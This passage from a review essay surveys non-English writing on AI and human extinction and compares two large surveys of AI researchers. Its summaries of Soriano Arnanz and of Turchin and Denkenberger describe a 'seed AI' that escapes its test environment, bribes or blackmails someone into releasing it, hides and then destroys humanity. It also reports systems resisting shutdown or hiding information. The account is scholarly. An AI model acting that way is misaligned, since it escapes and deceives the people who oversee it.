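Bostrom's "The Vulnerable World Hypothesis" (2019) makes an argument very similar to Liu's. It compares invention to drawing balls from an urn that may contain a black ball, which represents a technology that destroys any civilisation that discovers it. An English reader who missed Liu's work would therefore still have met the central idea, although Liu's concept is 20 years older. Bostrom attributes the danger to a lack of effective policing and global governance, whereas Liu blames Western market economies for sacrificing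 the environment and safety to competition.

The 2020 article lists AI as only one of the dangerous fields. Liu (2024), in *底线思维与科技审度* ("Bottom-line Thinking and Reconsideration of Science and Technology"), gives AI more prominence and cites the AI boom and the feeble response to it as evidence for the 2020 article's argument.

### Critics of capitalism and other sceptics

Marxist authors also blame the economic system, but mostly for harms that fall short of extinction. Liu Haijun (2021) applies Marx's *Capital* to AI in *人工智能的文明作用及其发展悖论* ("The Civilising Role of AI and the Paradoxes of Its Development"). Liu argues that AI could give everyone more free time, but that under private ownership it makes workers useless, widens inequality and leaves people enslaved by things. Liu's solution is to replace private ownership of the means of production with socialist public ownership. Yuan Wei (2021),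 in *人工智能：统治人类还是服务人类？* ("Is Artificial Intelligence to Rule or Serve Human Beings?"), argues that AI's benefits and risks come entirely from how it is used, which depends on how a society organises production.

English-language critics such as the computer scientist Timnit Gebru similarly argue that talk of extinction distracts from the power of large companies. Neither version of the argument directly addresses the technical worry. Public ownership of a laboratory might reduce the pressure to release a system too early, but it would not fix a system trained with the wrong goal.

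Han Shuifa, a philosopher at Peking University, takes the danger seriously but is still an optimist. In *人工智能时代的人文主义* ("Humanism in the Age of Artificial Intelligence"), Han (2019) accepts that a superintelligence might dominate, enslave or even eliminate people. Han finds it inconsistent that many people deny that human nature must change and then despair at what AI may become. Han argues that people have been improving their own intellect while building these machines, and that from now on they will direct their own evolution. The argument resembles English-language transhumanism, and it depends on people improving fast enough.

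A more recent sceptic is 劉善雅 (2025), a bioethicist at the Chinese University of Hong Kong. The column *人類能逃離存在危機嗎？* ("Can Humanity Escape an Existential Crisis?") dates from October 2025, after more than 850 public figures and experts called for a halt to the development of superintelligence. 劉善雅 is less pessimistic about the threat, arguing that calculators did not put accountants out of work and that people usually adapt to new things. But 劉善雅 also recognises that AI has led to large layoffs in the United States, and warns that depending on AI for everything could weaken social life until humanity really did decline, even without a rebellion by machines.

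Yang (2026), in *超级智能与存在论难题的破解* ("Superintelligence and the Resolution of Ontological Dilemmas"), reports that some scholars call superintelligence new marketing talk or entertainment. Yang agrees that the industry's stories about it can do harm, but thinks these critics overlook what superintelligence would mean for human existence. Chen (2025), in *AI 时代的数智治理* ("Digital Governance in the AI Era"), wants to move beyond both utopian and doomsday stories.

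Bing Song, in *Applying Ancient Chinese Philosophy To Artificial Intelligence*, offers a cultural explanation for why some scholars are calmer. Confucianism, Daoism and Buddhism do not place people above the rest of nature, and the *I Ching*, or *Book of Changes*, treats constant change as normal. In Daoism, with its many immortals, AI could be "just another form of super-being". Song also mentions a simpler reason, that many Chinese philosophers don't expect machine intelligence to exceed human intelligence. The cultural explanation doesn't account for Zhao, who draws on classical Chinese thought but is deeply worried.

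### Development and the state

Several Chinese authors treat safety and development as parts of one task, whereas people writing in English who worry about extinction often present safety and rapid development as competing goals. Yao and Zhang (2024), in *人工智能生存性风险* ("Existential Risks of Artificial Intelligence"), write that existential risk from AI could end in human extinction and recommend "coordinating development and safety", an official phrase. They also want to close the gap in AI governance between rich and poor countries. They use "existential risk" broadly, saying that it has already caused social problems involving algorithms and jobs.

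This view also has critics in China. Liu Yidong wants control of the risks to come before innovation, and Zeng would accept slower progress. In *从二阶防控到四阶规避* ("From Second-Order Control to Fourth-Order Avoidance"), Weng (2025) of the Central Party School, which trains senior officials, asks how to prevent an AI "Chernobyl accident". Weng's proposals include safety thresholds, planning for the worst case and fault-tolerant backup systems, all of which are also standard tools of safety engineering in the English-speaking world.

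Xue Lan, who heads Tsinghua's Institute for AI International Governance, relies most openly on the state. Pekingnology (2026), a newsletter about China, translated his July 2026 interview with *People's Daily*. In it, he sorts the dangers into misuse, loss of control and wider social effects, almost the same three groups as in the *International AI Safety Report*, and calls loss of control the most concerning. He says people must keep ultimate control of AI and avoid a stage at which it improves itself without human engineers.

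Xue trusts the Chinese government to manage this. He says that no other country guides AI so actively and that China passes laws quickly when problems appear. Many English-speaking authors also want governments to regulate AI, but they often worry about how a government might use it. Xue doesn't raise that worry in the interview. He traces Western pessimism to memories of painful industrial revolutions and says that new technologies reached China only after they had matured. His explanation is as hard to test as Song's.

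This framing also includes distrust of American companies. In *China's AI Strategy*, an essay available in English translation, Di treats the American pursuit of superintelligence as a costly and risky bet. Such an argument can encourage caution about superintelligence, but it can also justify a Chinese strategy of spreading more ordinary AI through the economy, so it is not clear evidence of concern about extinction.

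### Reading statements made under political limits

Chinese scholars take a risk when they publicly contradict the Communist Party. Elmgren thinks experienced people usually avoid stating beliefs that conflict with party guidelines, and that a prominent person may sometimes repeat a message because they were told to. But experts have considerable freedom where leaders have not settled on a policy, and what they choose to say there is some evidence of what they think.

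A statement is better evidence of a scholar's private views if making it might have carried some risk. Xue's praise for the country's leaders shows little about what he privately thinks, because he was speaking to the party's newspaper. A later answer is a little more informative. The interviewer suggested that treating AI as a partner would mean recognising it as an agent in its own right, though people might still need to control it. Xue replied more firmly that people must keep ultimate control, and added, without being asked, that a growing number of people in the industry wonder whether it is time to pause.

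Liu Yidong's article also mixes politically safe claims with less safe ones. It blames Western capitalism, which fits official ideology, and most of its examples of dangerous research are American. These choices may not mean that Liu thinks Chinese laboratories are safer. The article's recommendation that scientists slow down or pause their most powerful research is harder to explain as an attempt to please the government, which has promoted AI since its 2017 national plan.

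Another suspicion is that such statements are meant for foreigners, and some clearly do have a foreign audience. In April 2026, at Senator Bernie Sanders's invitation, Xue and Zeng joined by video a discussion at the US Capitol about the dangers of runaway AI. *Can China and the U.S. Work Together on Preventing Human Extinction?* (Wong, 2026) describes the event. The English edition of the Fudan report by Yang and colleagues, written for an international conference in Shanghai, is dated June 2026, a month before the Chinese edition.

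But Xue and Zeng gave similar warnings to *People's Daily*, and Liu Yidong had studied ruinous technology for 22 years by 2020. Elmgren doubts that the scientists' speeches, mostly given to Chinese audiences, are a performance for foreigners. He finds it more plausible that some experts talk about AI safety to join an international class of far-sighted technologists, especially those who took up the subject recently and have said little of substance. That motive fits Zhang and Huang poorly, because both raised these concerns before ChatGPT made AI a worldwide topic.

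### How much is unclear or borrowed

Elmgren is sympathetic to the three scientists, but thinks that some of their views are fuzzy and have not faced enough criticism. His best evidence is the 2021 paper by Liu Yuqing and colleagues. In one section, they recommend evolutionary algorithms, which improve a program by repeated variation and selection, as a feasible way to give AI human values. In the next paragraph, they contradict themselves in a way that no translation error could explain, saying that this would be extremely difficult and that the only way is to copy a whole human brain.

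His standard of comparison is less fair. He measures the scientists against debate on LessWrong, an English-language forum where people have argued about AI risk for years. Speeches and interviews in any language rarely hold up to that kind of scrutiny. His essay also covers only three computer scientists, so his verdict does not extend to Liu Yidong's argument, which has gaps but is much more systematic.

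Some of the similarity to English work certainly comes from borrowing. *人工智能作为全球风险中的积极和负面因素* is a translation of a 2006 chapter on AI as a global risk by the American writer Eliezer Yudkowsky. Yang and colleagues rely on Bengio for their account of the technical risks and on the German philosopher Peter Sloterdijk for their idea of "spherical" risk, in which superintelligence changes the whole structure within which people live. English-speaking readers lose little by missing borrowed arguments, and the repetition of these arguments in Chinese is not independent evidence that the danger is real.

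The main texts are available in English to very different degrees:

| Text | Available in English |
|---|---|
| Zeng and colleagues on red lines | Original in English |
| Fudan report by Yang and colleagues | Full English edition |
| Zhao Tingyang's essay on superintelligence | Full translation |
| Xue Lan's interview | Translation |
| Zeng Yi's interview | Excerpts |
| Liu Yuqing and colleagues | Abstract, and quotations in Elmgren's essay |
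| Zhao Tingyang's 2022 book | A summary in Zhou's review |
| Yang's 2025 article on catastrophic risk | Abstract |
| Liu Yidong's 2024 article | Abstract |

The Berggruen Institute lists the contents of a Chinese collection that also includes an essay by Zhao, which describes unlimited technological progress as a possibly dangerous gamble. An English edition, *Intelligence and wisdom* (2021), contains reflections by nine Chinese philosophers. Some scholars in China write directly for foreign journals. For example, *Artificial Intelligence will not Replace Humans but Could Destroy Them* (Xie, 2025) appeared in a Lithuanian journal.

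The English abstracts can also omit or obscure what an article contains. The abstract of Yang's 2025 article attributes "scientist AI" to "Joshua", so a search for Bengio's name would miss it. The abstract of Liu Yidong's 2024 article covers the AI boom and the weakness of Western development, but not knowledge that leads to ruin.

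## Work in Spanish, French, Russian and Japanese

Authors who write in Spanish about AI and human extinction mostly start from the same few English books, such as Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence*. Most also add something, such as a legal proposal or an objection, and their reference lists help show which parts are new.

### A public lawyer on catastrophe

Soriano Arnanz (2023), who teaches administrative law at the University of Valencia, wrote *La inteligencia artificial y otros riesgos catastróficos o existenciales* ("Artificial Intelligence and Other Catastrophic or Existential Risks") as a chapter for a book about defending the Earth from asteroids. She argues that regulators have left too much to others. European data protection law relies on individuals to protect themselves by refusing consent, and the draft EU AI Act relied on developers to check their own compliance. She thinks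 that under such weak control, AI could come to endanger humanity before anyone noticed.

Some of her scenarios need only narrow systems, which do one kind of task. Malicious software could make a chemical plant release poisons, or it could cut the electricity that food production and water supplies depend on. Drones with facial recognition could hunt down members of a particular group. She finds a worldwide dictatorship like the one in George Orwell's *1984* less likely, because social media and online services offer a quieter way to influence people.

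In the other scenarios, a "seed AI" starts writing better versions of itself. It escapes its makers' test environment, or bribes or blackmails someone into releasing it, and hides while it grows stronger. It may then destroy humanity, without malice, to prevent interference or to reuse the materials.

Soriano Arnanz's comparisons with other dangers are less familiar. European lawmakers modelled the impact assessments in data protection law on environmental ones, and she has proposed borrowing another tool from pollution law, "best available techniques". Regulators identify the best methods an industry can practically adopt and use them to set requirements for every factory. Regulators could set common standards for non-discriminatory AI in the same way. The idea would be harder to extend to loss of control, because requiring the best available method helps little if no available method is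 good enough.

She also recalls that people once dismissed asteroid defence, and even discredited its advocates, because an impact was so unlikely. She thinks many institutions are making the same mistake with AI. But astronomers can estimate from craters and orbits how often large asteroids hit the Earth, and nobody has a comparable record for superintelligence.

Only five of the 43 works in her bibliography are in Spanish, and all five are about law. She bases the scenarios on English-language works, above all Bostrom's book and a 2020 classification by Alexey Turchin and David Denkenberger, which she cites six times. The legal comparisons contain more of her own thinking, although she takes part of the analogy between AI and pollution from the legal scholar Omri Ben-Shahar.

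### Humanity as a minor without guardians

The philosopher Jon Rueda wrote the essay *La adolescencia de la humanidad* ("The Adolescence of Humanity") around 2022 for the Observatorio de Riesgos Catastróficos Globales (ORCG), which promotes the management of global catastrophic risks in Spain and Latin America. The essay develops a metaphor from *The Precipice*, a 2020 book by the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord. A mammal species typically lasts about a million years, and ours has existed for about 200,000. Scaled to a human life of 80 years, humanity is 16, old enough to get into serious trouble and with most of its life ahead.

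Ord mentions in passing that humanity, as an adolescent, has no adults to set rules. Rueda builds on this remark by comparing humanity to the *menor emancipado*, or emancipated minor, whom Spanish law treats much like an adult. Rueda argues that humanity must accept a similar status and become mature enough for it, which includes valuing the lives of people in the very distant future. Rueda does not pursue a difficulty with the comparison, which is that an emancipated minor in Spain still needs someone's consent to borrow money or sell a house, while humanity can take far bigger risks without anyone's consent.

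Rueda gives AI one sentence, which cites Bostrom. Every work in the notes is in English except the Spanish Civil Code. That is hardly a fault, since the essay is meant to introduce Spanish readers to an existing debate. The adolescence metaphor has since reached them from another source. *Anthropic CEO shares his views on the risks of generative AI* (Garcia Taboada, 2026), on an Argentine university's website, summarises an essay in which Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, also asks whether humanity can get through its "adolescence".

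### ORCG's programme

ORCG's *Teoría de Cambio* ("Theory of Change") sets out the organisation's plans for 2024. ORCG works on AI, biological risks, and events such as a nuclear war or a huge volcanic eruption, which could block sunlight and ruin harvests worldwide. Its staff argue that the region needs its own specialists because policy proposals have to fit each country's institutions and officials listen to people they know and trust. They describe an audience of 680 million people in 20 countries with a common language, though the 20 include Brazil, where people speak Portuguese.

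The programme's most original work depends on geography. Argentina and Uruguay might still be able to feed themselves after a nuclear winter, so ORCG wrote a chapter on extreme food catastrophes that went into the working manual for Argentina's 2024–2030 disaster plan. On AI, ORCG took advantage of Spain's presidency of the EU Council in the second half of 2023, when negotiators were finishing the AI Act. ORCG says legislators adopted several of its proposals, but does not list them.

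Its case that AI is dangerous draws much less on local work. It cites only papers in English on cyberattacks, biological weapons, manipulation and systems that are hard to control. The organisation's existence is good evidence that some people in Spanish-speaking countries take the risk seriously, but weak evidence that they have developed a separate argument for it.

### Existential risk as a management problem

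In *Administración, inteligencia artificial y riesgo existencial*, written around the end of 2023, Pineda-Henao and Londoño-Cardozo complain that management scholars have almost ignored existential risk. Both have ties to the National University of Colombia. They argue that because conventional management puts efficiency, productivity and profit first, companies racing to build AGI will tend to improve their systems' capabilities before making sure the systems share human values. The winner might gain an overwhelming advantage over everyone else, or fail to control the step from AGI to superintelligence. Companies that only use AI add to the danger by replacing workers, which might contribute to a social and economic collapse.

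Pineda-Henao and Londoño-Cardozo look for remedies in three schools of thought that are influential in Latin America. Critical management studies examines how the pursuit of efficiency oppresses people. Critical organisational studies examines power, control and identity at work. Radical humanistic management aims to replace the dominant style of management with one that prioritises human dignity and the environment. They want scholars from these schools to help write regulations, teach future managers differently and study organisations that do not revolve around productivity. They also want treaties to prevent any company from gaining a dangerous lead in AGI.

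Some Marxist scholars in China also blame the economic system for AI's harms, but these two take extinction more seriously. Their evidence is weak because they deduce how AI companies will behave from a general picture of management, without examining any company's decisions. They also write of an "existential risk" to employability, which stretches the term far beyond its usual meaning.

They take their account of existential risk mostly from Bostrom, and the critics of Bostrom they discuss also write in English. But their criticism of management draws heavily on Latin American authors, such as Ernesto Gantman and Luis Montaño Hirose. Their main contribution is to bring the two literatures together.

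The Spanish paper and its English version, *Management, artificial intelligence, and existential risk*, both wrongly attribute the idea of "maxipok" to the Spanish philosopher José Ortega y Gasset, who supposedly wrote in 1914 that man is a "maxipok" being, always seeking a perfection he never reaches. Bostrom coined the word as shorthand for maximising the probability of an "OK" outcome. A reader who trusted either version would think that a central idea in the English debate had a Spanish origin. A reviewer who reads only English could study the whole argument, including the error, in the English version.

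### What Spanish newspapers printed

Newspapers give a better idea of what the Spanish public heard about AI risk than academic chapters, which few people read. In *Artificial intelligence in the public debate*, García-Orosa, González-Arias and colleagues (2026) searched the news database Factiva for the abbreviation *IA* and collected 2,705 articles published between December 2022 and November 2023, the first year after the release of ChatGPT. The articles came from six newspapers with different politics: *El Mundo*, *El País*, *20 Minutos*, *Infolibre*, *El Confidencial* and *ElDiario.es*. Over a third came from *20 Minutos*.

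The team then extracted passages containing *riesgo* or *riesgos* ("risk" or "risks") and removed irrelevant ones, such as those about venture capital (*capital de riesgo*). They kept passages that indicated who or what might suffer harm, and sorted them accordingly:

| What is at risk | Mentions | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Civilisation and humanity | 152 | 27.7% |
| Individuals | 145 | 26.5% |
| The economy | 98 | 17.9% |
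| Social groups | 57 | 10.4% |
| Institutions | 47 | 8.6% |
| Technological systems and infrastructure | 44 | 8.0% |
| The environment | 5 | 0.9% |

The first category is wider than catastrophic risk, since it includes disinformation campaigns and espionage as well as loss of control and nuclear war. It leads risks to individuals by only seven mentions, and the search would have missed a warning that used *peligro* ("danger"), *amenaza* ("threat") or *extinción* instead of *riesgo*. The published counts also contain an error. For *El Confidencial*, the team reports 111 passages containing the word "risk", but 282 after removing the irrelevant ones. The ranking of the top two categories is therefore uncertain, although large-scale dangers were clearly a major theme.

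Events abroad drove much of the coverage. Civilisation and humanity received 42 mentions in November 2023, when Britain hosted the first AI Safety Summit. Another peak, of 31 mentions in May, is more likely to have come from Geoffrey Hinton leaving Google at the start of the month to speak freely about AI's dangers than from the public statement that compared the risk of extinction from AI to pandemics and nuclear war. García-Orosa and colleagues link the peak to the statement, but it came out on 30 May, too late to explain much of the month's total.

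Journalists and the newspapers accounted for 28.6% of the voices in the debate, governments and regulators for 25.6%, companies for 21.5% and academics for 15.9%. Members of the public and non-governmental organisations together made up less than 9%.

Bostrom and the signatories of the open letters, including Elon Musk, were among those who amplified the largest risks. Several articles suggested that technology companies encourage talk of extinction for their own benefit. Politicians preoccupied with a distant apocalypse may not regulate what companies do now, and people who see AI as unstoppable may forget that companies decide how to build it. One article suggested that Musk signed the call for a pause to give his new AI company time to catch up.

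Others played the risks down. The investor Marc Andreessen compared believers in AI risk to an apocalyptic cult. Nick Clegg, then an executive at Meta, mentioned earlier panics about radio and bicycles. Bill Gates called the risks real but manageable. Óscar Cordón, a professor of AI at the University of Granada, said that worrying about superintelligence now was like worrying about overpopulation on Mars.

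García-Orosa and colleagues think the suspicion about companies' motives is plausible. Their study can show that newspapers printed it, but not whether it is true. Andreessen and Clegg also had commercial reasons to want less alarm, so doubts about motives don't support one side over the other.

The study's examples come largely from the English-language debate. One of the articles it quotes most appeared in *El Confidencial* but came from the *Wall Street Journal*. Cordón is one of the few people quoted who work in Spain, and his joke about Mars is a well-known line by the American computer scientist Andrew Ng. A count of Spanish opinion based on these articles would therefore include a good deal of translated American opinion.

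### Critics of the existential framing

Antonio Diéguez, a philosopher of science at the University of Málaga, makes the fullest recent case against this way of talking about AI. In *El apocalipsis*, Diéguez (2026) describes it as technological millenarianism, a new version of old religious hopes and fears about the end of the world. In his account, technology magnates say that an uncontrolled superintelligence would destroy humanity, that a well-designed one would save it, and that only they know how to build the good one, so governments should leave them alone. Salvation might also mean replacing humanity with something supposedly better, and Diéguez asks why people should care whether their replacements share their morals.

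He recommends containing Silicon Valley, which he considers more urgent and easier than containing AI. He also recommends Ortega's *Meditación de la técnica*, which describes a "crisis of desires" in which people have ever more technical means and lose sight of what they want them for. Ortega did hold this view, unlike the one the Colombian article attributes to him.

Diéguez's suspicion fits executives who use fear to resist regulation, but it fits Eliezer Yudkowsky badly, because he wants governments to shut down the research those executives depend on. Even where the suspicion is right, a warning can be true although a company profits from it. Diéguez says that nobody knows what will happen, and he gives equally little credit to extreme optimists. Of his 16 references, 13 are by authors writing in English, and most of the people he criticises are American or British.

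An earlier essay in the same magazine, Letras Libres (2024), dismissed apocalyptic predictions as conjecture with no basis in real data or existing applications. But a Colombian essay, Sur's *La inteligencia que inquieta*, reports that the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio told a Spanish-speaking interviewer in May 2026 that there is already empirical evidence of AI systems acting against instructions and hiding information. Such evidence means the worry no longer rests on conjecture alone, though it doesn't show that extinction is likely.

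Other critics object to the choice of subject. Cortina (2026), in *¿Inteligencia artificial comunicativa?*, observes that large technology companies take care to keep the public interested by announcing astonishing innovations. *The day that AI became the new villain of the movie* (2026), a column in the Catalan newspaper Ara, contrasts debate about the apocalypse with a "low-intensity" extinction that has already begun.

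Latin American specialists often complain that the global debate overlooks the region's problems. Prosic's *Principales hallazgos del Informe internacional sobre la seguridad de la IA* (2025), a set of slides from the University of Costa Rica, describes a September 2025 workshop at the British embassy in Mexico City, where more than 30 Latin American specialists discussed what the *International AI Safety Report* means for the region. They concluded that the region's risks come from applying and governing AI rather than from training models. The slides describe a "divorce" between global worries about alignment and control and the region's real troubles, such as inequality, disinformation and weak institutions. They call this a regional consensus, but one workshop of this size is weak evidence for that.

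In *La Singularidad en Inteligencia Artificial*, written for a Latin American science forum, Asplanato (2026) separates two ideas of the singularity. Asplanato considers the first, a "functional" singularity, urgent and already observable. The second is whether a machine could become a person, which remains an open question. Asplanato thinks the real challenge for Latin America is democratic governance.

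The workshop's conclusion and Asplanato's are both about priorities. Neither denies that AI could cause a catastrophe, so a reviewer would be wrong to code either as sceptical about extinction. A country that trains no advanced models may sensibly spend its effort on how its officials use them. It would still suffer if a system trained elsewhere got out of control, which is why ORCG wants every country to prepare for risks that may begin anywhere.

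Some Latin American authors want to join the global debate on different terms. *Alineación de la Inteligencia Artificial* (Gómez, 2025), a theoretical review from Uruguay, calls alignment an urgent global challenge that needs an inclusive response. *La IA es un poder*, a text on a Colombian regional government's website, recommends slowing the growth of language models until the world agrees on rules. It says bias and false answers are reason enough to slow down, and adds that superintelligent machines might ignore their makers' intentions.

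### Independent argument or local reception

The five texts with the most to say about catastrophe follow a similar pattern:

| Text | Main sources on catastrophe | Main local addition |
|---|---|---|
| Soriano Arnanz | Bostrom, Yudkowsky, Turchin and Denkenberger | Lessons from European data protection and pollution law |
| Rueda's essay for ORCG | Ord, Bostrom | The emancipated minor of Spanish law |
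| ORCG's programme | English-language papers | Opportunities in particular countries |
| Pineda-Henao and Londoño-Cardozo | Bostrom | Latin American criticism of management |
| Diéguez | Ord, Bostrom and Yudkowsky, whom he criticises | Ortega on technology |

Most of the reasons these texts give for expecting a catastrophe are therefore already available in English. They add ideas about what to do about the danger, who is responsible for it and whether people should talk about it in terms of catastrophe. They would be more useful to someone comparing policy ideas than to a reviewer collecting scenarios, who would gain little from them.

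Most English-speaking authors on the subject also cite Bostrom, so citing him does not make an author a mere follower. The pattern also depends on search terms, because a search for *riesgo existencial*, like one for its Chinese equivalents, favours authors who know the English literature. Work with stronger local roots may never use the phrase. The programme of an August 2026 lecture series at El Colegio de México (2026) includes talks on the power of AI companies over democracies, the exposure of Mexican workers and inequality in the Spanish-speaking world. None of the titles mentions extinction. Regional databases probably hold more research of this kind, but much of it would fall outside a review of catastrophic risk in any language.

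Andrade (2023), writing in Argentina, says in *Problemas filosóficos de la inteligencia artificial general* that Spanish-language authors have not given AGI due attention. If Andrade is right, the Spanish-language literature on extreme risk was still small in 2023, and an English-only review from that time would have missed little of it. Bas Graells and colleagues had a similar impression when they wrote their Spanish review of English papers, but neither they nor Andrade counted the Spanish-language publications.

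Some Spanish texts are translations of English work rather than responses to it. Ríos Rojas, Payne and colleagues wrote a report in English for Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, and an online program translated it into Spanish as *Construcción de una interfaz ciencia-política para abordar la Gobernanza Global*. The program turned the number of footnote 16 into the word *dieciséis* and the Future of Humanity Institute into "el Futuro de la Humanidad", dropping the word "institute". A search for Spanish documents could return this translation, and a reviewer who also had the English original would then count the same work twice.

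### French, Russian and Japanese authors

Nine years before Diéguez, the French computer scientist Jean-Gabriel Ganascia also treated predictions about superintelligence as a kind of millenarianism. In *Le Mythe de la Singularité* ("The Myth of the Singularity", 2017), he disputes the idea that machines will soon surpass people and take over their own development. Ray Kurzweil supports this prediction by pointing to the steady growth of computing power. Ganascia replies that a past trend may not continue, and that faster computers are not necessarily more intelligent. He also distinguishes a machine that acts without supervision from one that is autonomous in the philosophical sense, which would choose its own goals.

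He compares the singularity to Gnosticism, a group of ancient religious movements that hoped to free the spirit from a flawed material world. Like Diéguez, he is suspicious of technology companies, and calls them arsonist firefighters because they warn of a danger they are helping to create.

Ganascia's doubts about machine ability are less convincing now because AI has advanced so much since 2017. His point about autonomy does not refute the main English-language argument, because a system could resist shutdown while pursuing a goal that people gave it. His criticism of the companies does not depend on either point. The book appears to have no English translation, but Ganascia summarized his position in a 2018 *UNESCO Courier* piece that is available in English.

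Other French-speaking authors disagree. In *Le Fabuleux Chantier* ("The Fabulous Project", 2019), the mathematician Lê Nguyên Hoang and the computer scientist El Mahdi El Mhamdi argue that making AI "robustly beneficial" is an urgent task. They pay particular attention to the algorithms that recommend videos to billions of people. Hoang had published a technical plan for alignment in English in 2018.

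Alexey Turchin, on whom Soriano Arnanz relies heavily, is Russian. His book *Структура глобальной катастрофы* ("The Structure of the Global Catastrophe"), from around 2010, covers many possible causes of human extinction, how they might combine, and the biases that lead people to misjudge them. It also has an English version. Turchin translated Yudkowsky's chapter on AI as a global risk into Russian. Soriano Arnanz cites this chapter, which is also available in Chinese.

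Turchin and Denkenberger wrote their classification of AI catastrophes in English. They argue that the possible disasters differ by stage: before an AI system begins to improve itself, while it is escaping human control, and after it has taken over. In the last stage, even a system designed to be friendly might have a flawed idea of what is good for people. They conclude that no single safety measure can work at every stage. Because the paper was in English, a Russian author's ideas reached a Spanish legal scholar without anyone having to read Russian. The example supports the view that reviews limited to English miss little, at least when authors choose to publish in English.

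The Japanese AI researcher Hiroshi Yamakawa has proposed "post-singularity symbiosis", the study of how people could survive and live well alongside superintelligence that they may be unable to control, a situation many English-speaking safety researchers hope to avoid. He wants researchers to study how such systems would behave, look for ways to guide them towards coexistence, and strengthen people's ability to adapt. He published an English version of the proposal in 2024. In a 2019 article in English, *Peacekeeping Conditions for an Artificial Intelligence Society*, he argued that a society of many AI systems could keep the peace among its members more easily than people can, because computers could share and check one another's goals. Whether that peace would protect people depends largely on whether powerful systems would have any reason to include them.

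Koichi Takahashi's 2018 paper on the future of machine intelligence is a clearer example of a gap. It was published in Japanese, and an English-only search would have missed it for about five years, until a translation, *Scenarios and Branch Points to Future Machine Intelligence*, appeared in 2023. The paper describes four scenarios. In the first, a single superintelligence gains a decisive advantage. In the second, politics or competition prevents any system from doing so. In the third, many systems of similar ability depend on one another, and in the fourth, machines never reach the human level. The paper also examines which physical and technical limits would determine which one occurs.

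The views of these few authors are not enough to show what French, Russian or Japanese scholars in general think. English readers can easily find Ganascia, Turchin and Yamakawa because all three have also published in English. Scholars who have never published in English may hold quite different views.

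## Which researchers and publics the surveys reach

Language can affect who receives a survey, who answers it and how they understand the questions. Two large surveys of AI researchers seem to give opposite pictures of their views on extreme risk. In a survey by the research group AI Impacts, the typical respondent gave AI a 5% chance of causing human extinction or something similarly bad. In one by a team at University College London (UCL), only 3% of respondents named existential risk as their main worry.

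### From a list of names to a set of answers

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues) reports the results of the AI Impacts survey of October 2023. The sampling frame was everyone who had published in 2022 at one of five leading AI conferences (NeurIPS, ICML, ICLR, AAAI and IJCAI) or in the *Journal of Machine Learning Research*. All six venues publish in English. The team collected about 21,800 names and found email addresses for 20,066.

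O'Donovan and colleagues, the UCL team, drew their sample from arXiv papers submitted between January 2020 and February 2024 in four categories: AI, machine learning, computer vision and language. They found 165,226 authors and invited 99,516 of them at random. Their sampling frame is wider than the AI Impacts frame, which consists of people whose papers had passed review at a competitive venue. The UCL frame includes people who apply AI in other sciences and social scientists who study its effects.

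In the invitation, the AI Impacts team said only that the survey was about "the future of AI progress", because an email about extinction might attract mainly people who already worry about it. The team offered $50 for about 16 minutes' work, after a pilot showed that payment raised the response rate substantially. People in some countries could only direct the money to charity, which may have made them less likely to take part. The team also sent at least four reminders. The UCL team paid nothing and sent two reminders.

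UCL's questionnaire and the questions AI Impacts has published are in English. Researchers can co-author an English paper without writing English well, so some may find it hard to answer questions in writing. Most AI Impacts questions ask for a number or a choice from a list. UCL's question about worries asks for a written answer, and about 540 of the 4,260 respondents left it blank. If people less comfortable in English skipped it more often, the results give too much weight to fluent speakers. O'Donovan and colleagues do not report who skipped it.

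| Stage | AI Impacts, 2023 | UCL, 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Invitations | 20,066 | 99,516 |
| People who opened or started the survey | 3,270 | 7,595 |
| People who finished it | 2,650 | 5,318 |
| Responses analysed | 2,778 | 4,260 |
| Analysed, as a share of invitations | 14% | 4% |

The teams calculate their response rates differently. AI Impacts reports 15% because it leaves out 1,607 emails that bounced, and UCL reports 7.6% because it counts everyone who started. By either method, more than four in five people who received an invitation did not respond. *Non-response bias*, the error that occurs when people who answer a survey differ from those who do not, could therefore be large.

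AI Impacts ran another round in 2024, but the results do not seem to have come out. Katja Grace, who leads the survey, wrote in July 2025 that they should be out soon, in reply to a forum post requesting newer figures (AlexChalk, 2025, *AI Researcher Surveys with Similar Results to Katja Grace, 2024?*). AI Impacts' *FAQ* on its methods still listed them as "coming soon" in October 2025, and none had appeared on its blog by January 2026. The most quoted figures therefore still date from October 2023, and AI has advanced a great deal since then.

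### Why the answers look so different

AI Impacts gave each respondent one of three questions about extinction, chosen at random, and gave everyone a more general question about the long run. The preprint, which Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) posted under the same title, contains these results:

| What respondents estimated | Answers | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that AI advances cause human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% |
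| Chance of the same outcome because people cannot control advanced AI | 661 | 10% | 19.4% |
| Chance of the first outcome within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% |
| Chance that AI which outperforms people at every task has extremely bad effects in the long run, such as extinction | 2,704 | 5% | 9.0% |

The means are higher than the medians because a minority of respondents gave very high probabilities.

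The second row's median is higher than the first's, which is inconsistent because failing to control AI is only one of the ways AI could cause extinction. Different people answered the two questions, and naming a specific cause may have made the danger easier to imagine. A change of wording can therefore move the median by five percentage points, which matters when comparing regions.

UCL's main question on the subject was "What one thing most worries you about AI?" The team read 3,718 written answers and gave each up to three codes. The most common were malicious use (10.6% of answers), misuse (9.9%) and misinformation (8.8%). Existential risk was coded in 3.4%. Separate codes covered "alignment and control" (4.0%), advanced AI (2.0%), unspecified worries about safety (1.6%) and human disempowerment (1.0%), and some of these answers are clearly about loss of control. Together, these four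 codes and existential risk cover at most 12% of answers, since some answers may have more than one of them. That is still a minority, but up to four times the headline figure.

The two surveys are compatible. A researcher can think extinction has a 5% chance and still worry most about misinformation, which is already happening. AI Impacts got similar results when it asked a question closer to UCL's. Of 1,345 people who rated 11 possible harms, 86% thought false information deserved substantial or extreme concern. A catastrophe caused by a powerful AI system with the wrong goals ranked seventh for extreme concern. Respondents to both surveys were also fairly hopeful. In the AI Impacts survey, 68% thought good long-run outcomes were more likely than bad ones, and in UCL's, 87% thought AI's benefits were at least equal to its risks.

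Other English-language surveys differ just as much, and none of these differences comes from translation. Grace and colleagues mention a 2022 survey of researchers in natural language processing, in which 36% agreed that AI could plausibly cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as an all-out nuclear war. In another study, AI experts put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 3%, while superforecasters, people with an excellent record of predicting events, put it at 0.38%.

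### What the teams say about each other

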